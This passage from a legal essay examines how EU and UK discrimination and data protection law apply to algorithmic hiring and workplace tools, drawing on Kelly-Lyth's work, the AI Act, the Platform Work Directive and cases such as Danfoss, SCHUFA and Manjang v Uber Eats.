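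No court has adopted the deterministic test, and its proponents acknowledge that nobody had spelled it out before. They also hedge in the technical part of the paper, where they write that the variables must be "highly associated and possibly even deterministically related". Judges do not treat "but for" as the whole test either. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship. The framework is meant to identify the clearest cases, and a tool it does not flag may still discriminate directly in some other way.

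Parviainen prefers to look at both the share of people at a disadvantage who belong to the protected group and the share of the protected group that the proxy excludes. She sets no threshold, but suggests that a link is likely if either figure is close to 100 per cent. She applies this to a real CV-screening tool that, according to an audit, treated the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the best signs of future performance. She concludes that the name is inextricably linked to sex because it excludes nearly all women, but that lacrosse might not be, since some women play it.

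The result for "Jared" is sensible, but the second proportion cannot justify it, because nearly all women lack any given rare feature, as do nearly all men. "Jared" differs from other rare features because parents give the name to boys, which is a causal explanation of the kind Weerts and colleagues require.

Some critics reject "but for" reasoning about race and sex. They object that its claims cannot be verified, because nobody can change a person's race and observe what happens. They also argue that race and sex shape schooling, work and how other people behave, so it is unclear what should stay the same when one imagines an applicant of another race. Defenders answer that the method forces an auditor to state exactly what caused the worse treatment. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties but keep the method because courts routinely compare claimants with a hypothetical person.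 This is a good reason for litigators to use the method, but it does not answer the critics' objections.

Parviainen also proposes a way to cover more proxies. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of protected characteristics, including language and genetic features, and she argues that the Charter applies to hiring software because EU data protection law applies to that software. But the Charter allows employers to justify even direct differences in treatment, so a claimant who relied on it would lose much of the advantage of claiming direct discrimination.

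### Bias learned from past decisions

The subjective route would cover models that use no criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Since a manager's unconscious bias already counts as direct discrimination in UK law, Kelly-Lyth, Adams-Prassl and Binns argue that the same bias must count when a model has learned it from past recruiters' decisions. In the suitability-score example, slow speech and active verbs would then be evidence of direct discrimination, and the court would not consider whether the score was an appropriate way to choose staff.

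The argument depends on why men dominate the training data. If the only reason is that few women applied, as may have been true at Amazon, the comparison with implicit bias fails. Kelly-Lyth sees an advantage in software, because investigators can examine a model's training data in a way they can't examine a manager's past experience. But the data may not reveal what the recruiters were thinking.

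She also recognises that merit and prejudice can be hard to separate. Slow speech and active verbs might predict high sales, but if they do so because the employer's clients prefer men, a model that predicts sales is partly predicting sex. Using it for promotions could then be direct discrimination, since under *Bougnaoui* (2017) an employer may not treat people worse merely to satisfy its clients. Subjective discrimination is the route that would cover the most software, but it is also the least developed. Kelly-Lyth offers no method for deciding how much of a prediction reflects skill and how much reflects the clients' preference. Weerts and colleagues left subjective discrimination out of their framework because judges have decided such cases intuitively, without a test that anyone could apply to a machine.

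Parviainen finds some support for it in EU law. In *CHEZ*, an electricity company had placed its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, and the court said this would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the decision. She combines this with work by the legal scholars Colin Campbell and Dale Smith, who would count a characteristic as a ground for a decision if it shaped the decision-maker's reasoning. If an audit showed that a tool chose "Jared" and lacrosse because past discrimination had filled the records with men, an applicant could argue that sex had determined the tool's rules.

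She goes further for tools built on large language models, whose proxies may be impossible to identify. An applicant might argue that the training data, which came from the real world, presumably contained human prejudice that shaped the result. Parviainen admits that this is wider than the test in *CHEZ*. It would also remove most of the difference between direct and indirect discrimination, because the same presumption applies to almost any model trained on human records.

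Her approach to the burden of proof is more practical. She argues that a court could infer less favourable treatment from a tool's results, without an explanation of how it works. The burden could move to the employer once an applicant showed four things:

- she met the criteria in the job advertisement;
- she had a protected characteristic, or an association with one;
- the employer did not choose her;
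- a similar test application without signs of the characteristic did better.

An employer that could not explain its tool would then probably lose, so the rule would in effect limit employers to tools they can explain. Testing a language model with paired applications is difficult because the model can give different results for the same CV, so one better result might be chance. Parviainen concludes that such tests are unlikely to be conclusive for these models. Submitting many pairs would reduce the problem, but few applicants could do this without help.

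### Tools that work worse for some groups

Some tools fit neither route. A face recognition system may make more errors with black women because developers trained it on too few photographs of them. This can happen without any criterion linked to race or sex and without any influence from a biased recruiter. Kelly-Lyth concedes that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover such errors, but she finds it "artificial" to deny that the women suffer them on grounds of race and sex.

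This is one of the harder cases for Kelly-Lyth's view that the law needs no reform. A worker could still claim indirect discrimination, but Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company arguing in its defence that face recognition is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. Judges could extend direct discrimination to these errors, as Kelly-Lyth's argument suggests they should, but she cites no judgment that has done so.

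In *Discriminación algorítmica*, Capellà Ricart (2024) proposes to stop trying to fit such cases into the two categories and instead to set accuracy standards for each social group, including groups defined by a combination of characteristics. A tool's results against those standards would be the starting point for finding discrimination. This suits face recognition well, because everyone agrees on what a correct match is, but it is less suited to hiring. A model that predicts biased managers' decisions equally accurately for men and women could meet the standard and still repeat the bias.

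Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, keep the two categories but draw the line differently. They argue that discrimination is direct only if the decision-maker regards the person's characteristic as a factor in favour of the adverse treatment. Parviainen uses their work to extend direct discrimination to software, but their definition could equally restrict it, since it is doubtful that a statistical model regards anything as a reason. Kelly-Lyth responds to doubts about the dividing line by arguing that it was always blurred, and that the problem went unnoticed in human decisions because the true reasons for them were so hard to discover.

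### Who is liable

Gerards and Xenidis warn that a victim may not know whether to hold the developer, the seller or the employer responsible. Kelly-Lyth answers that the employer is the obvious party to sue. The employer's responsibility is simple to establish for indirect discrimination, because using the tool is the employer's practice. It is harder to establish for direct discrimination, because judges have usually looked for an individual wrongdoer and then considered whether the employer is liable for that person's actions.

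Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer can be liable for direct discrimination even if no individual's thinking was discriminatory. If a company's paper form deducted five points from everyone who had attended a girls' school, the company would discriminate directly whatever the scorer was thinking. She sees no reason for a different result when software makes the deduction. In her view, it should not matter whether the employer built, bought or licensed the tool, or whether a manager formally took the decision after the tool had in effect made it.

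The EU directives provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" in employment, without specifying who must have committed it. Australian law requires a "person" to engage in the discriminatory treatment, and Sheard (2022), whom Kelly-Lyth cites for the contrast, suggests that a system deciding without any human input may not meet this requirement. Kelly-Lyth's conclusion is partly a prediction, because the directives leave it to member states to decide who is liable, and she says only that national laws seem unlikely to let an employer escape liability by automating the decision.

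Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a scholar of EU law, proposed in 2021 that employers should be able to plead the absence of human agency as a defence. Kelly-Lyth objects that courts would then face the same kinds of question that arise when an employer is held liable for its staff's actions. The defence would also give employers a reason to remove people from decisions, since a company could escape liability for a biased choice by leaving it entirely to software instead of a manager. Her own rule avoids this and gives the worker an identifiable defendant. It does not settle whether an employer that bought a discriminatory tool can recover its losses from the supplier, and Kelly-Lyth accepts that liability within the supply chain needs more work.

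## Proof, access to information and enforcement

Even when a rejected applicant can identify a defendant, she may be unable to show that anything went wrong. Kelly-Lyth describes this as a paradox. Automated decisions leave records that managers' private judgements never did, including each applicant's inputs, score and result. Anyone with access to the system could measure how each group fared and often trace the criteria that mattered, but the applicant sees only her own rejection. Citing psychological research, Kelly-Lyth adds that people are also less likely to perceive discrimination when an algorithm is behind it.

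### Evidence that would shift the burden of proof

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a tool shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. A rejected woman who obtained those figures would have most of what she needs for a prima facie case of indirect discrimination. For a direct discrimination claim, Kelly-Lyth suggests a simulation that reruns the same application through the tool with the protected characteristic changed. If the score rises, she thinks the burden of proof should shift to the employer.

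Neither method requires the claimant to know how the model works, which is Kelly-Lyth's answer to the worry about "black boxes", models so complex that even their developers cannot explain a particular result. Once the burden of proof has shifted to the employer, the lack of an explanation works against the employer. It may be unable to rebut a claim of direct discrimination or, in a claim of indirect discrimination, to justify a practice it does not understand.

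She supports this with *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case from Denmark. The employer paid individual supplements under a system so opaque that staff could not tell why one person earned more than another. On average, men earned 6.85 per cent more than women. The EU Court of Justice held that if a woman showed such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay practice was not discriminatory.

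*Danfoss* is good authority that equality law can be enforced despite opacity, but the workers' side in that case already had figures for the average pay of men and women. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool has no equivalent figures. Kelly-Lyth therefore distinguishes technical opacity, which she thinks courts can handle, from the "man-made opacity" of employers that withhold their data.

### No right to the employer's records

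Two later judgments show how little EU equality law helps with this. In *Kelly* (2011), University College Dublin refused a man a place on a social work course. He believed he was better qualified than some of the women it accepted and asked to see their applications. The court held that the law on the burden of proof gave him no right to see them. In *Meister* (2012), a software company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview and would not say whether it had hired anyone else. The court held that she had no right to know either. But it added that a national court could presume discrimination partly from a refusal to disclose anything, along with other facts such as the company's acceptance that her qualifications matched the job.

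Gerards and Xenidis suggest that a national court could treat an employer's refusal to disclose how its algorithm performs as contributing to a prima facie case, because EU law requires national remedies to be effective. Kelly-Lyth welcomes the idea but does not think it would be enough. A court can draw an inference from a refusal only after somebody has suspected discrimination, asked for information and sued. Most rejected applicants will do none of these things, and EU equality law relies mainly on individuals to bring claims.

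### Data protection rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to information that equality law does not. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may take such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract, but must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Kelly-Lyth's 2025 slides list both articles under "Achieving transparency".

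In 2023 Kelly-Lyth thought Article 22 would often not apply, because managers commonly treat a score as one factor among several. The EU court has since interpreted the article more broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), which concerned a German credit agency that gave banks a score for each customer's likelihood of repaying a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An employer that nearly always follows a tool's score can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by having a manager formally make the decision.

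It is still unclear where Article 22 applies, and Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, considers that the judgment has added to the confusion. The case concerned one organisation scoring people for another, so it applies less neatly to an employer that runs its own software. Older guidance from the EU's data protection authorities partly covers such employers, since it disregards token human involvement. A decision still falls outside Article 22 if a manager really weighs the score against other evidence.

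*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claimed the information was a trade secret had to give it to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

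That suggestion comes close to the simulation Kelly-Lyth wants for direct discrimination claims. A woman who learned that her score would have risen if she had attended a different school might have found a proxy. But the explanation would cover only her own data, and for an indirect claim she needs to know how other women fared. Kelly-Lyth's main objection to data protection rights, that they are "highly individualised", still applies after both rulings. Hundreds of applicants could in theory pool their answers, but Kelly-Lyth notes that mass access requests face practical barriers.

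UK law has moved in the opposite direction. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations take fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they process special category data. That category includes health and ethnic origin but not sex or age, so the exception would not stop a tool from rejecting women based on ordinary CV data. Applicants keep the right to challenge a decision, and Fisher Phillips' *What US Employers Need to Know About AI Hiring Bias Laws* notes that the 2025 Act leaves the Equality Act in place. This fits Kelly-Lyth's diagnosis, because the prohibition on discrimination is unchanged but one possible source of evidence has become less certain.

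### From a voluntary scheme to published assessments

Kelly-Lyth's first proposed remedy, in 2021, was a voluntary "transparent recruitment scheme" to encourage employers to publish figures on how their hiring tools score different groups. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the UK's data protection and equality regulators, would have run it together. Employers may already have these figures, because the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing, and a proper assessment of a hiring tool may include calculating them. But employers with bad figures have the most reason to stay out of any voluntary scheme, and claimants need those employers' figures.

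By 2023 she wanted legislators to make publication compulsory. In *Algorithmic management*, Kelly-Lyth and Thomas (2023) set out criteria for an assessment that begins when developers design a system and continues while an employer uses it. They would judge the system's effects against the Good Work Charter, a synthesis of the legal rights and ethical principles that apply at work. They present the assessment as a complement to general rules, because legislators cannot foresee every harm in every workplace.

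In the same year, Kelly-Lyth, Adams-Prassl and others wrote a blueprint that sets out the proposed duty in wording close to that of legislation. The table compares the proposed duty with the existing one.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Proposed algorithmic management impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before high-risk processing of personal data | Every year, for all algorithmic management systems |
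| Contents | The processing, its necessity, the risks and the safeguards | How the system works, its effects (with figures where relevant), the safeguards and whether they are effective |
| Consultation | Workers' views "where appropriate" | Worker representatives, with a record of what changed in response |
| Publication | None required | A public version without confidential detail; the full version for worker representatives and regulators |

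The draft falls short of Kelly-Lyth's own standard. Her 2023 article asks for information "in a specified format and to a specified standard", so that a prospective claimant or trade union can use it and compare employers. She also cites Sheard's call for agreed standards on which statistical tests to run. The blueprint's list of contents does not expressly require results by sex, race or any other protected characteristic, and its list of working conditions to assess does not mention hiring. An employer could write a thorough report on workload and stress that gave a rejected applicant nothing to support a discrimination claim. To help discrimination claimants, a legislator would have to add the equality figures from the 2021 scheme.

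The proposal has had some influence in the UK, though Parliament has not enacted it. Thomas's organisation, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), has developed a voluntary version, the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which is described on the UK government's website. In March 2024 members of the House of Lords, with IFOW's support, proposed amending a data protection bill to make employers assess high-risk systems that affect work. The bill, which was meant to reduce regulatory burdens, lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation, which closed on 30 September, asked for views on workplace monitoring technologies.

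### Objections to compulsory assessments

Cost is the most obvious objection, and it was part of the minister's case against Byrne's clauses in 2018. Assessing every system annually, with consultation, is a heavy burden for a small firm that has bought a scheduling app. The assessment may also reveal little, because a firm that hires six people a year cannot generate meaningful figures for each protected group. Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors argue that employers save money by finding faults before they deploy a system, which is plausible for large systems. Limiting the duty by the size of the employer or the importance of the decision would remove much of the objection, but their draft covers all employers.

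Employers also need data on their applicants' characteristics before they can compare results, and people may not want to disclose their ethnicity or a disability to a company that is judging them. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes some UK employers that collected this information to monitor their systems for bias and kept it out of the hiring decision. In the EU, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended the legal basis for processing data for certain kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

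Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing outcomes than to publishing the model. A vendor may have good reason to conceal the model's features and their weights, but the share of women who passed reveals little about how the software works. The blueprint would allow employers to remove confidential detail from the public version, and notes that EU law already protects confidential information that employers share with worker representatives. Employers may redact too much, so somebody with access to the full version would have to check.

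Box-ticking is the most serious worry because there is already evidence of it in existing assessments. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Some had not completed an impact assessment before processing applicants' data, and many of the assessments it reviewed fell short of the legal requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Many employers had not fully considered whether their tools produced biased results. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* adds that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, and that many did not give candidates the information they needed to challenge a decision.

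These employers were willing to talk to the regulator, so employers in general may be doing worse. The findings support Kelly-Lyth's view that unpublished assessments achieve little, since nobody outside the firm could see which ones were poor. They also suggest that a new duty would fail in the same way without a regulator able to enforce it. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of employers, which Mondaq reports includes regular testing and monthly reviews for bias. But employers that neglected a legal duty may also neglect these expectations. Publication would let unions and claimants do some of the checking, provided the law also punished employers that published nothing.

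### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Kelly-Lyth criticised two EU proposals from 2021, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, for failing to give workers the evidence they need. The AI Act regulates AI mainly as a product. It classifies most software for hiring and managing workers as "high-risk" and places most duties on the vendor, whereas the GDPR places them mainly on the employer. In *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management*, Kelly-Lyth objected that vendors would certify their own compliance with vague standards, such as the requirement that training data be sufficiently "representative", and that the certificates could become "rubber stamps". She also wanted workers to have access to the technical documentation. The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery firms. She found this proposal stronger, but it gave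 applicants no information and did not mention equality outcomes.

The EU adopted both laws in 2024, with changes that answer some of these criticisms.

| Kelly-Lyth's criticism of the draft | Adopted text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: vendors assess their own workplace tools | Largely unchanged | High-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: affected people receive no information | Employers must tell workers, their representatives and applicants about the system; people can request an explanation of a significant decision | Duty to inform applies from 2 December 2027; the position on explanations is unclear |
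| AI Act: workers cannot see the technical documentation | Workers still cannot, but public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it | Vendors' duty to produce it applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive: nothing for applicants | Applicants must receive information about the systems used to select them | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive: nothing specific on equality outcomes | Platforms must evaluate effects on equal treatment at least every two years and give the results to workers' representatives | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |

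The dates for the AI Act come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to apply (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification rules and the main duties. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not expressly cover it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, so workers probably cannot use it until the classification rules take effect. The Act's ban on most systems that infer workers' emotions already applies.

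Even when the postponed duties take effect, the AI Act will not provide what Kelly-Lyth asked for. Its duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights applies mostly to public bodies and private providers of public services, so it leaves out most private employers. An applicant will learn that an employer used a tool, and perhaps how it affected her result, but she will not receive any figures for other applicants. The adopted text does expressly allow member states to protect workers better, which Kelly-Lyth had feared the Act would prevent.

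The directive is closer to her proposals. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* credits the blueprint team, which included her, with several of the directive's provisions and says 43 million gig workers gain new rights. Platforms must give their data protection impact assessments to workers' representatives, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Courts hearing claims under the directive can order a platform to disclose evidence, which goes further than *Kelly* and *Meister*. However, platforms do not have to publish the assessments, and the directive does not prescribe a format for results by protected group.

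It also leaves out everyone who does not work through a platform. A courier's representatives can now demand an evaluation, but a supermarket cashier's representatives cannot, even if similar software schedules both workers. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) treats this as a gap and, five years after the two drafts, again proposes annual published assessments for all employers. He also shares Kelly-Lyth's view of discrimination law and its problems of evidence.

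### Manjang v Uber Eats

The best-known UK case on algorithmic discrimination at work ended before a tribunal could decide it. Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work, he had to pass checks in which the app compared a selfie with his stored photograph. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform and told him it had found "continued mismatches", according to his solicitors, Bates Wells.

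Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats asked the tribunal to strike it out. Personnel Today reports that the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the ruling in September 2023. The tribunal had set aside 17 days for the full hearing, which was due to start in November 2024, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024). The parties settled in late March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so the tribunal never tested whether the software was racially biased. Manjang had by then returned to the platform.

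The case supports Kelly-Lyth's account of the obstacles. Manjang had an advantage over most applicants because he could see the check fail repeatedly, but he still needed outside money. The EHRC states in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that it and the App Drivers and Couriers Union paid for the claim. The union argued that the number of selfies the company demanded amounted to racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. After two and a half years, the claim was still at a preliminary stage.

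Even if workers had better access to information, employers facing strong evidence would have good reason to settle. A settlement may be the best result for the worker, but it gives judges no chance to adapt the law to software, as Kelly-Lyth wants them to.

Complaints to equality bodies offer another route. In the Netherlands, a student, Robin Pocornie, complained that exam software had trouble detecting her face because she is Black. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and required her university to disprove it. The university did so in 2023, using its records of her exams. In February 2025 the institute upheld a complaint that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated by sex. Campaigners had placed advertisements and used the platform's figures to show how many men and women saw each one.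 The institute's decisions are not binding, and neither complaint concerned an employer's treatment of its staff, but the two cases show the burden of proof working much as Kelly-Lyth describes. The campaigners succeeded because advertisers can see the audience figures, but job applicants cannot see comparable data about an employer's hiring tool.
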